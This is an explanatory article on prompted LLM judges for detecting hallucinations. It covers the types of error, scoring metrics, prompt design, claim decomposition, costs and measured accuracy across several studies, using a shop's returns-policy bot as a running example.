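# Prompted LLM judges for detecting hallucinations: accuracy, cost and bias

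## Hallucinations and the prompted judge

A large language model (LLM) writes fluent text whether or not its facts are right, and readers often cannot tell from the text alone. One way to catch the errors is to ask another language model to check the text. This second model, called the judge, works from a written prompt, with no training specific to the task.

Suppose a shop's support bot receives the returns policy along with each customer's question. The policy allows 30 days, but when a customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes, the bot answers 60. Before the reply goes out, a second model receives the policy, the question and the reply, and is told to decide whether the policy supports the answer. If it decides the policy does not, the shop can block the reply or pass it to a member of staff.

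### Two standards, five kinds of error

The bot's answer is a hallucination, which is a statement in a model's output that is false or unsupported by the material the model was supposed to rely on. Factuality means agreement with the world, and faithfulness means agreement with a supplied source, whether or not the source is right. If the shop extended its returns window to 60 days last week and forgot to update the document, the bot's answer is true but unfaithful, while an answer of "30 days" would be faithful but false. A judge given only the old document should still reject the 60-day answer if the shop asked it to check faithfulness.

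Researchers have not always distinguished factuality from faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) measures factuality against world knowledge, but notes that other authors measure it against the source, which makes the two terms synonymous. Older work on summaries and translation instead distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source cannot confirm. The addition may be true, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Their example is an answer about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* that includes a completion date for the manuscript, which is absent from the reference text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its definitions.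 Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

Recent tests mostly follow the scheme in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which divides factuality errors into two types and faithfulness errors into three. The examples below come from the survey.

| Type | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. | Reliable knowledge of the world |
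| Factual fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. | A search wide enough that finding nothing counts as evidence |
| Conflict with context | The source places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region; the summary places it in mountain ranges. | The source |
| Logical inconsistency | A solution reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. | The response itself |
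| Breach of instructions | The user asks for a question in Spanish translation; the model answers the question. | The user's instructions |

The last type fits the definition loosely. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a test item in which the only marked fault in a reply about biosensors is that it contains spaces, which the user had forbidden. Benchmarks count this type of fault even though it involves no false statement, so a judge's score on "hallucination" may include a good deal of checking whether replies followed instructions.

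A judge may also lack information it needs. Liu and colleagues ran the five types as five separate yes/no tasks and supplied source text only for conflicts with context. For the two factual types, the judge saw only the original question and the response. It had to decide from what it had learned in training, although the written criterion required reliable evidence that a claim was false. For conflicts with context, the criterion instead required the judge to hold the response to the source "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world".

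### What "no further training" means

The company that built the judge trained it on general text and general tasks. The user doesn't train it further, so the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Instead, the user puts the criterion in the prompt. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, gave ChatGPT an article and a summary, asked for a yes or a no, and stated their whole standard in one remark: "consistency means all information in the summary is supported by the article". If the shop decides to accept "about a month" for 30 days, it adds a sentence to the prompt, and the new standard applies from the next reply.

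A trained detector learns its standard from examples instead. Developers label texts as supported or unsupported and fit the weights of a model, usually a small one, to the labels. FactCC, one of the detectors that Luo and colleagues compared with ChatGPT, was trained on article sentences that its developers had deliberately corrupted. Sampling methods put the same question to the same model several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. They need no source, but they give little warning when the model repeats the same mistake every time. Methods that read internal states train a classifier on the network's activations to predict whether a sentence is true. This requires labelled data and access to the activations, which most commercial models do not offer.

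That last restriction probably explains much of the judge's popularity. Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, reviewed 50 studies from 2023 to 2025, excluding methods that check against a supplied document. Sixteen methods needed the model's internals or its word-by-word probabilities, and 34 needed only the output. The most common technique was using an LLM as a judge, which 17 methods did. The categories overlap, since some of the 17 use a strong judge only to label data and then train a small detector on the labels.

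### The first judges

Much of the groundwork dates from March to June 2023. Luo and colleagues tested their yes/no prompt on six sets of news summaries. Without training for the task, ChatGPT beat the best earlier detectors on three sets and trailed them on the other three. It tended to judge summaries consistent. On five of the six sets it passed more than 95% of the consistent summaries, but it also passed many inconsistent ones, apparently because their wording resembled the article's. For example, one article reported that people on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income. The summary dropped "half of", and ChatGPT still judged it consistent. When shown the same summary next to a correct one, ChatGPT picked the correct one and identified the missing words.

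Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, combined the judge with sampling. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and drew 20 further versions of each. They then asked a model whether each version supported each sentence of the original passage. A yes scored 0, a no scored 1, and the average was the sentence's hallucination score. This prompted variant did best of the five they tried, but they called it "quite computationally heavy". At eight sentences per passage, checking one passage takes about 160 prompts. When they replaced the 20 versions with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation between the method's scores and human ratings of the passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

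Two months later, *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results on a large benchmark. It contains 35,000 samples, of which ChatGPT generated 30,000 and people labelled 5,000. For each generated item, the judge saw either the correct answer or the hallucinated one, chosen at random, so guessing would score about 50%. ChatGPT judged 62.59% of the question-answering items and 58.53% of the summaries correctly. Giving it facts retrieved from Wikipedia raised the question-answering score to 76.83%.

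*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish LLM judges. It tested them as a cheap substitute for human votes on which of two chatbots had given the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This figure does not transfer to hallucination detection, because people may prefer an answer that contains a falsehood. The paper also named the first biases in LLM judges: towards an answer's position in the prompt, towards length, and towards the judge's own writing, though its data could not establish the last. On basic mathematics, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials across ten problems, including some problems it could solve when asked directly. Adding a reference solution to the prompt cut that to three.

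These models are long out of date, and current judges score much higher on most kinds of error. How much supplying evidence helps judges, and how much the biases that Zheng and colleagues named affect them, are still open questions.

### Scoring a judge

Suppose a judge checks 100 replies, of which 10 contain a hallucination.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 7 | 3 | 10 |
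| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The miss rate is the share of hallucinated items that the judge passes, here 3 of 10, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the judge flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 88 of 100, or 88%.

A judge that passes everything would beat that 88%, scoring 90% while catching no hallucinations. When hallucinations are rare, most items are sound, so a judge can score well by flagging very little. In HaluEval, 977 of the 5,000 human-labelled responses contained a hallucination, so passing every one would have scored 80.5%. The best of eleven models in Li and colleagues' main comparison scored 80.42%, though ChatGPT scored 86.22% in a follow-up experiment in the same paper. Vicuna, a small open model, scored 19.48%, almost exactly what a judge would get by flagging everything.

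Balanced accuracy removes the problem by averaging the accuracy on each class. The judge in the table is right on 70% of the hallucinated items and 90% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. The judge that passes everything gets 0% and 100%, which averages to 50%, the same as random guessing.

Many papers report macro-F1 as well or instead. For a single class, F1 combines two questions: how many of the items given this label deserve it (precision), and how many of the items that deserve it got it (recall). With the hallucinated class as the target,

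F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses) = 14 / (14 + 9 + 3) = 54%.

The same calculation for the sound class gives 93%, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 73%. Like balanced accuracy, macro-F1 is low for a judge that passes everything (47% here). But it also depends on prevalence, the true share of items that contain a hallucination. If half the items contained hallucinations, the same judge with the same two error rates would have a macro-F1 of 80%, while its balanced accuracy would not change.

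The choice of metric can decide which judge a team picks. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) describes two judges at Meta, tested on 1,000 items of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other items. Judge B caught 57% and correctly passed 92%. Judge B scored higher on accuracy and macro-F1, but Judge A scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%.

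Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because they use judges to compare models. The measured gap between two models' rates equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. For the judge in the table, the multiplier is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so a true gap of ten points is measured as six. Balanced accuracy is this multiplier plus one, divided by two, so it ranks judges in the same order. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting judges by balanced accuracy found the one that ranked the models best 75% of the time, against 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for accuracy.

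The argument is sound for ranking models but weaker for the shop, because balanced accuracy weighs both errors equally, and a false promise that reaches a customer may do far more harm than a good reply held back for a minute. Judges with similar balanced accuracy can also make very different errors. On conflicts with context, Liu and colleagues measured nearly identical balanced accuracy, about 83%, for OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-6-sol and for a much cheaper Perplexity model that returns only a label and its probabilities. The OpenAI model missed 5.9% of the hallucinations and falsely flagged 28.8% of the sound responses, while the Perplexity model missed 31.5% and falsely flagged 3.2%. A shop that cared mainly about false promises would want the OpenAI model, but one with few staff to review flagged replies might well choose the Perplexity model.

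### The price of skipping the training set

A prompted judge is ready to use as soon as someone writes the criterion, while a trained detector first needs labelled examples. Alansari and Luqman consider this dependence on well-labelled data the main weakness of trained detectors. Once in use, however, a prompted judge costs money for every reply it checks. Liu and colleagues paid about $30.80 for 9,852 verdicts from gpt-6-sol, or roughly a third of a cent each, and each verdict took about two seconds. At that price, a shop whose bot sends a million replies a month would pay about $3,100 a month to check them all.

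The judge is also a language model, so it can hallucinate too. Bestetti and colleagues describe how a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge, or shares the biases of the model it checks, can approve a false claim or flag a true one. A user who has labelled no examples cannot directly measure how often this happens.

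## From prompt to verdict

To check a reply, the shop's software assembles a prompt, sends it to the judge and converts the output into a decision. Choices at each step can change the verdict, even when the model and the reply stay the same.

### What the prompt contains

A prompt for the shop's judge might have these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the reply makes any claim that the policy does not support. |
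| Criterion for "hallucinated" | At least one factual claim contradicts the policy or adds something the policy does not support. |
| Criterion for "sound" | The policy supports every factual claim. Omissions, greetings and fair paraphrases do not count against the reply. |
| Evidence | The returns policy |
| Question | How long do I have to return these shoes? |
| Response | You have 60 days. |
| Allowed output | One word: "hallucinated" or "sound" |

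The two criteria are shortened from those Liu and colleagues wrote for conflicts with context. The task, criteria and allowed output stay fixed, and the software fills in the rest for each reply.

The criterion for "sound" matters because a judge without further guidance might flag "I'm happy to help", which, strictly speaking, the returns policy does not support. Liu and colleagues therefore listed what the judge should let through, including missing details, refusals to answer, harmless introductory phrases and reasonable inferences. They also used the criteria to separate types of error. For example, their criterion for fabrication excludes wrong dates because those count as contradictions.

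### From text to decision

The model receives all the parts as one text, divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has no separate step for looking up "60" in the policy. It uses the whole text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and one of them becomes the output. If the judge immediately answers with a single word, it has to compare the reply with the policy within the calculation that produces that word. If it writes out its reasoning first, each new token is added to the text, and the verdict can build on the intermediate steps.

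The software then has to parse the output to extract a verdict that a program can use. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, allowed their judge three answers, "Correct", "Incorrect" and "I am not sure", and converted them to 1, 0 and 0.5. Their prompt states twice, once in capitals, that only these answers are allowed. Even when the model complies, a program that searches for "correct" will also find it inside "incorrect".

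Many judges return JSON, a text format with named fields, so a program can read the verdict from one field and an explanation from another. The user still needs a rule for output that does not match the expected format. If the software treats such output as a pass, a technical failure looks the same as a reply without hallucinations.

### Direct questions, examples and reasoning

The simplest prompt asks for the verdict directly. A user can also add worked examples or tell the judge to reason in a set way first. Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluJudge*, compared these options at Atlassian, a software company where a language model comments on proposed changes to code. In one of their examples, a programmer changed how a program fetches a user's record, and the model gave an expert-sounding warning that attackers could now tamper with database queries, though the change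 had not touched any.

The judge received each comment with the diff, which lists the lines the programmer added and removed. It rated the comment from 0 (the diff supports every claim) to 4 (the diff supports none of them or contradicts them) and briefly explained the rating. Human annotators had marked 32 of the 143 comments in the test set as hallucinated. Two models served as judges, each with four prompts.

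| Prompt | What it adds | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, GPT-5.1 | Average cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing beyond the definition, scale and output format | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.9 cents (Gemini 3), 0.4 cents (GPT-5.1) |
| Worked examples | Five rated comments, one for each level of the scale | 0.79 | 0.67 | Up to 0.1 cents more than direct |
| Multi-step reasoning | A fixed series of checks before the verdict | 0.79 | 0.74 | Up to 0.3 cents more than direct |
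| Tree of thoughts | A case for the comment, a case against it, a claim-by-claim comparison with the diff and a check of its scope, then a synthesis | 0.85 | 0.76 | 1.4 cents (Gemini 3), 1.1 cents (GPT-5.1) |

The direct prompt was the cheapest and came second with both judges. Multi-step reasoning cost more and did slightly worse, possibly because both models can reason before answering even when the prompt does not ask for it, so the fixed series of checks may have added little. The set is also small, so a handful of verdicts could produce a three-point gap. With GPT-5.1, tree of thoughts beat the direct prompt by one point at nearly three times the cost, which is weak evidence for the longer prompt.

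A direct judgment took roughly 3,000 input tokens on average. Only about 300 of these were instructions and the rest were mostly the diff, so shorter instructions would have saved little. Tree of thoughts added about 500 tokens of instructions and lengthened the output from fewer than 90 tokens to about 500 with Gemini 3 and 660 with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's output cost eight times as much per token as its input, so the longer output accounts for about nine tenths of what tree of thoughts added to that judge's cost. The output counts include only the answer and its explanation, and any hidden reasoning would cost extra.

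Atlassian's system writes more than 40,000 comments a month. At the average prices for Gemini 3, checking 40,000 would cost about $360 with the direct prompt and $560 with tree of thoughts.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared the verdicts with developers' reactions to 557 comments. Between 67% and 72% of the comments that the judge passed had a thumbs-up, depending on the model and prompt, which they took as good alignment. But 66% of all the comments had a thumbs-up, so a judge that passed everything would have done almost as well. A thumbs-down may also mean that a comment was accurate but unhelpful. The comparison with human annotators is much better evidence that the judge works.

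### Examples from the same source

Worked examples helped far more when they concerned the same source as the text being judged. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, built a judge, FaithJudge, to check summaries of articles. Its prompt includes other summaries of the same article, annotated by humans. The annotators marked each hallucinated passage and the relevant parts of the article, and labelled the passage as unwanted, benign (true, but absent from the article) or questionable.

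A prompt can include annotated examples to guide the judge. One test of this approach used FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten annotated summaries each. The articles are hard cases, chosen because earlier detectors had often disagreed about their summaries. For each summary, the judge saw the other nine summaries of the same article with their annotations. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy reached 84.0%, against 68.8% for the best prompt without examples. GPT-4o rose from 65.9% to 79.5%, but Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, did not improve.

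These figures leave out the benign and questionable cases. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as hallucinations too, o3-mini's score still rose from 65.2% to 77.6%. Its score also rose by between 4 and 10 points on three other datasets of summaries, question answering and descriptions of businesses. As the number of examples grew, the judge caught more hallucinations and raised slightly more false alarms.

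Some of the gain probably comes from cases where two models misread the same sentence of an article, because the annotation on one summary then nearly gives the judge the answer for the other. HalluJudge used the same five examples for every diff, so they could not help in this way.

FaithJudge therefore needs human annotations for every source it covers. That works for a leaderboard, where each new model summarises the same articles, but not for most uses where the source changes with every question. The shop is a partial exception because nearly all the questions it gets about returns concern one policy. Staff could annotate a few dozen replies and reuse those annotations until the policy changes.

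### Splitting the response into claims

A judge that assesses a whole response may overlook one false statement among many true ones. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives this as its reason for checking each claim separately. Results from Liu and colleagues are consistent with this: Perplexity's decision model caught 57% of the responses with one marked conflict with the source, but 96% of those with three or more. Some of that difference may arise because a response with more errors gives a judge more chances to find one. The larger gpt-6-sol caught 91% of the responses with one marked conflict.

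To check claims, one prompt asks a model to list them, and a second asks the judge whether the evidence supports each one. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, turns the answers into a score:

hallucination score = 1 − (supported claims / all claims)

Suppose the shop's bot replies: "You can return the shoes within 60 days. They must be unworn and in their original box, and we refund the price to your card." This contains four claims:

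1. The customer can return the shoes within 60 days.
2. The shoes must be unworn.
3. The shoes must be in their original box.
4. The shop refunds the price to the customer's card.

If the policy supports all but the first, the score is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

The score measures how much of a response lacks support. If the bot added 16 correct statements, the score would fall to 0.05, but the customer would still have the wrong deadline. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore flags the whole answer if any claim fails.

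The stricter rule, which flags a reply if the judge rejects any of its claims, produces more false alarms as replies get longer. A judge that seems accurate on individual claims can therefore be unusable on long replies. If it wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%, of fully supported replies with four claims, and 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, of those with twenty.

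In Cherif's own test of the formula, the judge barely distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones. On 600 answers from four small models, its scores had an AUROC of 0.510. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance. Cherif got 0.510 only after reversing the scores, because the raw scores were slightly higher for correct answers. The judge had given nearly every answer a similar score. The experiment used models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, so it provides little evidence of how the formula would perform with a strong judge.

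### What splitting can lose

A claim can become unclear when it is separated from its original sentence. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" leaves the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is, so the pronoun should be replaced with Einstein's name.

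Missing conditions are harder to notice. Suppose the bot correctly writes, "Unless they are faulty, the shoes must be unworn", and the splitter keeps only "The shoes must be unworn". The policy accepts faulty shoes in any condition, so the judge may flag a claim that the bot never made. To prevent this, *Retromorphic Testing* tells the splitter to keep negations, quantities, times and words that express possibility or obligation.

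The splitter is usually a language model too, and it may correct the text without flagging the change. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, changed a year in the biographies of 176 well-known people and prompted a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to split them into claims. When the instructions included correcting false facts, 4.3% of the model's claims replaced information in the biography with information from its training. Under five other instructions that didn't ask for corrections, the figure was at most 0.2% to 0.5%.

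Even those low figures include other splitting errors, which made up nine of the ten claims flagged with a prompt modelled on FActScore, an early method of checking claims. Four of the nine read "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet", probably because the software had cut the text at the full stop in "St. Louis". Yen did not measure how silent corrections affect final verdicts, but if the splitter changes the bot's 60 days to 30, the judge will approve a claim that the customer never saw.

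Several splitting prompts guard against this. *FactReasoner* (2025) tells the model not to change information, even when it is wrong, and to replace pronouns with names. *Decomposed Entailment* has the splitter copy claims word for word, which preserves any errors but can leave pronouns in place. *TriQua* (2026) also gives the splitter the user's question, so it can turn a bare reply of "60 days" into a full claim about returning shoes.

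In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), the best method first restored the missing context and then split one sentence at a time. With Gemini 3 Pro, it reached an F1 of 81.8 for word overlap with human-written lists of facts. Some of the gap may come from harmless differences in wording.

Whether splitting a text into claims improves the verdicts depends on the judge. *FaithLens* (2025) found some improvement for its trained detector, while *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no consistent gain across text lengths and checker strengths. Figures from Tamber and colleagues suggest that weaker judges benefit more. Averaged over four sets of summaries, Llama-3.1 8B had a balanced accuracy of 67.8% when it checked claims and less than 59% when it judged whole summaries. GPT-4o scored 73.0% on claims and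 about 77% on whole summaries. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not account for all of either gap, but the extra step may not help a strong judge.

### Labels, ratings and probabilities

A label is the easiest output to use, but it does not show which verdicts were close. A rating does, but the user must then decide which ratings count as hallucinations, which can be difficult. On HalluJudge's scale, for example, a rating of 1 means that the diff supports most of a comment's claims, yet the paper defines a comment with even one unsupported claim as a hallucination.

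Cherif also asked models to rate their confidence in each of their own claims from 1 to 10. The score is one minus the average rating divided by ten, so ratings of 9, 9, 8 and 2 give 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The method reached an AUROC of 0.688, the best of the six in the benchmark but still far from reliable.

A judge can also state a probability. Liu and colleagues asked gpt-6-sol for a verdict and its estimates of how likely each label was. The model generates these estimates as text, like the rest of its output, and nothing in the procedure ties them to how often it is right. In their tests, gpt-6-sol was clearly overconfident.

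A different kind of probability comes from token scores, which are the probabilities the model calculates before a token is chosen. Suppose that, at the verdict position, the model gives "hallucinated" a probability of 0.60, "sound" 0.30 and all other tokens together 0.10. Counting only the two allowed labels, the probability of a hallucination is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or about 67%. This method needs no extra output, but as Bouchard and Chauhan point out, many commercial interfaces do not provide token probabilities. It also works less well when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning usually contains the conclusion already and the label merely repeats it. Decision models avoid the access problem because they return a probability for each label as part of their normal output.

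Either kind of probability lets the user move the threshold. The shop could flag every reply with at least a 30% chance of containing a hallucination, which would catch more false promises but also hold back more good replies. With only a label, the shop would have to rewrite the prompt, which might not have the same effect.

### Judging without evidence

If the prompt contains no evidence, the judge can compare the response only with its stored knowledge. This is useless for the shop, because no model learned the shop's returns policy in training. The judge could establish only that 60 days is a plausible period.

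A judge may be able to check well-known facts from memory alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, had a judge choose its own criteria, weight them, score the answer on each from 1 to 10 and combine the scores. In their example, the judge checked the answer "Norway" to the question of which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics. It recalled that the games were in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and correctly rejected the answer with a score of 1 out of 10. But the arithmetic looks doubtful, because a weighted average can be 1 only if every criterion scored 1, and the judge reported no problem under "temporal consistency", which carried 20% of the weight. A structured explanation does not guarantee that the score came from the steps it describes.

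Memory is less useful for detecting invented facts. Liu and colleagues reproduce a test item that lists the "chromoflare device" among the important inventions of the 20th century. No such device exists, but a judge without evidence can infer this only from having no memory of it, and it may also have no memory of a real but obscure device. The option to answer "I am not sure" lets the judge avoid guessing if it can detect that it lacks the relevant information.

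Early judges did poorly on some tests. Bouchard and Chauhan tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on six sets of questions. On one set of arithmetic problems, the best judge of Gemini's answers had an AUROC of 0.51, while a method that compared repeated answers to the same question reached 0.88. On trivia questions answered by a small Llama model, Yang and colleagues measured 0.56 for plain self-evaluation and 0.67 for a 7-billion-parameter judge that chose its own criteria. Further training raised that judge's score to 0.86, but it no longer worked from a prompt alone.

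Larger current models contain much more knowledge that they can use to judge a claim. In tests by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol was given no evidence and still reached a balanced accuracy of about 82% on both factual contradictions and fabrications.

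## How often the judge is right, by kind of error

That 82% comes from a test of one judge on different kinds of error. Liu and colleagues took responses from six existing datasets and matched each dataset's labels to the five types of hallucination. The test covers 9,852 items but 8,460 distinct records, because many responses were used in both factual tests. The study compares several decision models, but the figures here are only for gpt-6-sol.

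| Type | Datasets | Items (hallucinated) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | FAVABench, HADTest | 1,621 (344) | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | FAVABench, HADTest | 1,616 (339) | 82.1% |
| Conflict with context | RAGTruth | 2,675 (943) | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency | ContraDoc, ROSCOE | 1,646 (538) | 77.1% |
| Breach of instructions | IF-RewardBench | 2,294 (1,600) | 78.9% |

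The scores for individual datasets vary much more than these five scores, which lie within six points of one another. The kind of error may therefore matter more than it appears to from the five scores alone.

| Dataset | Where the errors come from | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVABench, contradictions | ChatGPT and Llama made them unprompted | 17% | 48% | 67.3% |
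| FAVABench, fabrications | ChatGPT and Llama made them unprompted | 41% | 22% | 68.4% |
| HADTest, contradictions | GPT-4o planted them | 28% | 12% | 80.4% |
| HADTest, fabrications | GPT-4o planted them | 8% | 7% | 92.6% |
| RAGTruth | Six models made them when working from a source | 6% | 29% | 82.7% |
| ContraDoc | Planted in news, Wikipedia articles and stories | 31% | 13% | 77.7% |
| ROSCOE | Annotators found them in step-by-step reasoning | 63% | 7% | 65.2% |
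| IF-RewardBench | 16 models made them when following instructions | 14% | 28% | 78.9% |

The pooled score for factual contradictions, 81.6%, is higher than the score on either dataset because it combines a high catch rate from one with a low false-alarm rate from the other. About two thirds of the contradictions come from FAVABench, where the judge flagged many responses and so caught most of the contradictions. But 88% of the sound responses come from HADTest, where it flagged few. The plain average of the two scores, about 74%, is probably a better guide to how the judge would do on replies from a single source.

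Planted factual errors also seem easier to catch than those that models make unprompted. GPT-4o inserted a single error into each of HADTest's hallucinated responses, and two annotators confirmed it. An invented device with an odd name may stand out in an otherwise ordinary answer. FAVABench's fabrications include exaggerated and unverifiable claims as well as invented things, and the judge caught 71% of the invented things but only 54% of the other fabrications.

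Excluding planted errors gives a fairer idea of how much having the source helps the judge. For errors that models made on their own, gpt-6-sol scored 67% to 68% on FAVABench, where it had to rely on stored knowledge, and 83% on RAGTruth, where it had the source. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

### Which errors get past the judge

A contradiction may be hard to notice even when the judge has the whole text. In ContraDoc, gpt-6-sol caught 93% of the contradictions created by inserting a sentence, but only 53% of those created by replacing one. This is probably because an inserted sentence conflicts with something the document still states outright, while a replacement removes the original statement and leaves only indirect evidence of it elsewhere. The judge caught 90% of changed numbers and negations, 71% of contradictions in content, and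 40% of those in a character's perspective or emotion, though there were only 58 of the last kind.

In ROSCOE, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on solutions to arithmetic problems and between 48% and 61%, close to guessing, on the other three kinds of reasoning. Different definitions may explain part of the low accuracy, because ROSCOE's annotators were also asked about incoherent reasoning, while the judge's criterion covered only contradictions.

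Conflicts with a source were easier to detect. The judge caught 95% of the responses in which annotators had marked an evident error and 78% of those with only subtle errors. Its balanced accuracy was similar for question answering (81%), summaries (82%) and texts written from structured data (79%). Among responses that broke instructions, it caught 76% of those that broke one requirement and 98% of those that broke three or more. Its balanced accuracy was lower when the instructions were spread over several turns of a conversation (72%) than when they were in a system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model (85%).

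### Text to check against

Judges tend to be most accurate when the text they are given contains everything they need to reach a verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three samples from HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark built by a different team. Half the items in each sample count as hallucinated, so plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

| Sample | Evidence | Judges | Accuracy |
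|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers to questions, nearly all under 20 words | A short passage | 15 | 84% to 90% |
| 400 summaries | The full document | 3 | 69% to 70% |
| 200 general responses of 20 to 400 words | None | 3 | 53% to 56% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 88.4% on the short answers but did not judge the summaries or the general responses. Only GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 and JEV, a decision model, judged those. GPT-5.4 fell from 88.9% on the short answers to 69.3% on the summaries and 56.0% on the general responses, and GPT-4.1 mini showed a similar decline.

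On the general responses, all three judges were about as accurate as guessing, yet their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. Their confidence was no higher when they were right. With GPT-5.4, a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict only 51% of the time. Sending the least confident verdicts to a human reviewer would have helped very little.

Besides evidence, the samples differ in how many claims each text makes and how it was labelled. A summary makes several claims, any of which may be wrong, while most of the short answers make one. People labelled the general responses, but a summary counts as hallucinated if ChatGPT generated it as the hallucinated version, and Li and colleagues did not recheck those labels. The 69% is therefore not an upper limit for judges of summaries, and gpt-6-sol's 82% on RAGTruth's summaries suggests that a newer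 model can do better.

In a more controlled test, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared judges on the same items with and without the source document. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the items came from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with human labels for whether a document supports them. Balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The best judge without the document therefore scored 19 points lower than the weakest judge with it, although the three models' prices differ by a factor of more than ten.

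An example from RAGTruth shows why a stronger model cannot make up for missing source passages. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the retrieved passages did not give enough information. In fact, one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply sounds careful and nothing in it hints at the mistake, and a judge that saw only the reply found no error in any of three attempts. After it received the passages, the judge flagged the reply because of that price range.

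The result applies to faithfulness, because LLM-AggreFact's labels depend on the document. The experiment does not measure how well a judge can check facts from memory.

The judge needs only a small part of the source, if it is the right part. In a test on RAGTruth, a judge given the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 points. Replacing it with a plausible but wrong document did more harm, because the judge then reported errors far more often in answers that had none. For the shop, sending the judge only the returns section of a long policy may work about as well as sending the whole policy, provided the software picks the right section.

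Even when the judge has the right text, missing support can be harder to establish than a contradiction, because the judge has to rule out every sentence instead of finding one that conflicts with the claim. On legal claims, *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) finds that judges struggle more with missing support than with contradictions.

### When the label is wrong

All these scores measure agreement with the dataset's labels, some of which are wrong. On the short HaluEval answers, GPT-6 accepted 97.1% of those labelled correct and flagged 79.6% of those labelled hallucinated. The fifth it missed may include correct answers, because ChatGPT generated the answers labelled hallucinated and some of them are not wrong. For one question whose correct answer is "1930s", the answer labelled hallucinated is "the period of Great Depression".

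Li and colleagues estimated how much wrong labels matter on a subset of 240 answers. A member of the team reread all 36 answers that JEV or GPT-6 had got wrong according to the labels, plus six controls, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. A language model gave a second opinion on each, and a co-author settled the disagreements. Both judges had disagreed with the label on 26 of the 36 answers, and for 24 of these the evidence did not support the label. In 23 cases the benchmark had labelled a supported answer as hallucinated. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6's accuracy on the subset from 86.7% to 98.3% and reduced its errors from 32 to four.

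The corrected figure is probably somewhat too high. The team rechecked every item that counted against a judge, but only six of the 204 on which both judges agreed with the label. The recheck confirmed all six labels, but the team would have missed any of the other 198 items on which the judges and the label were wrong in the same way. The reviewers also belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the study.

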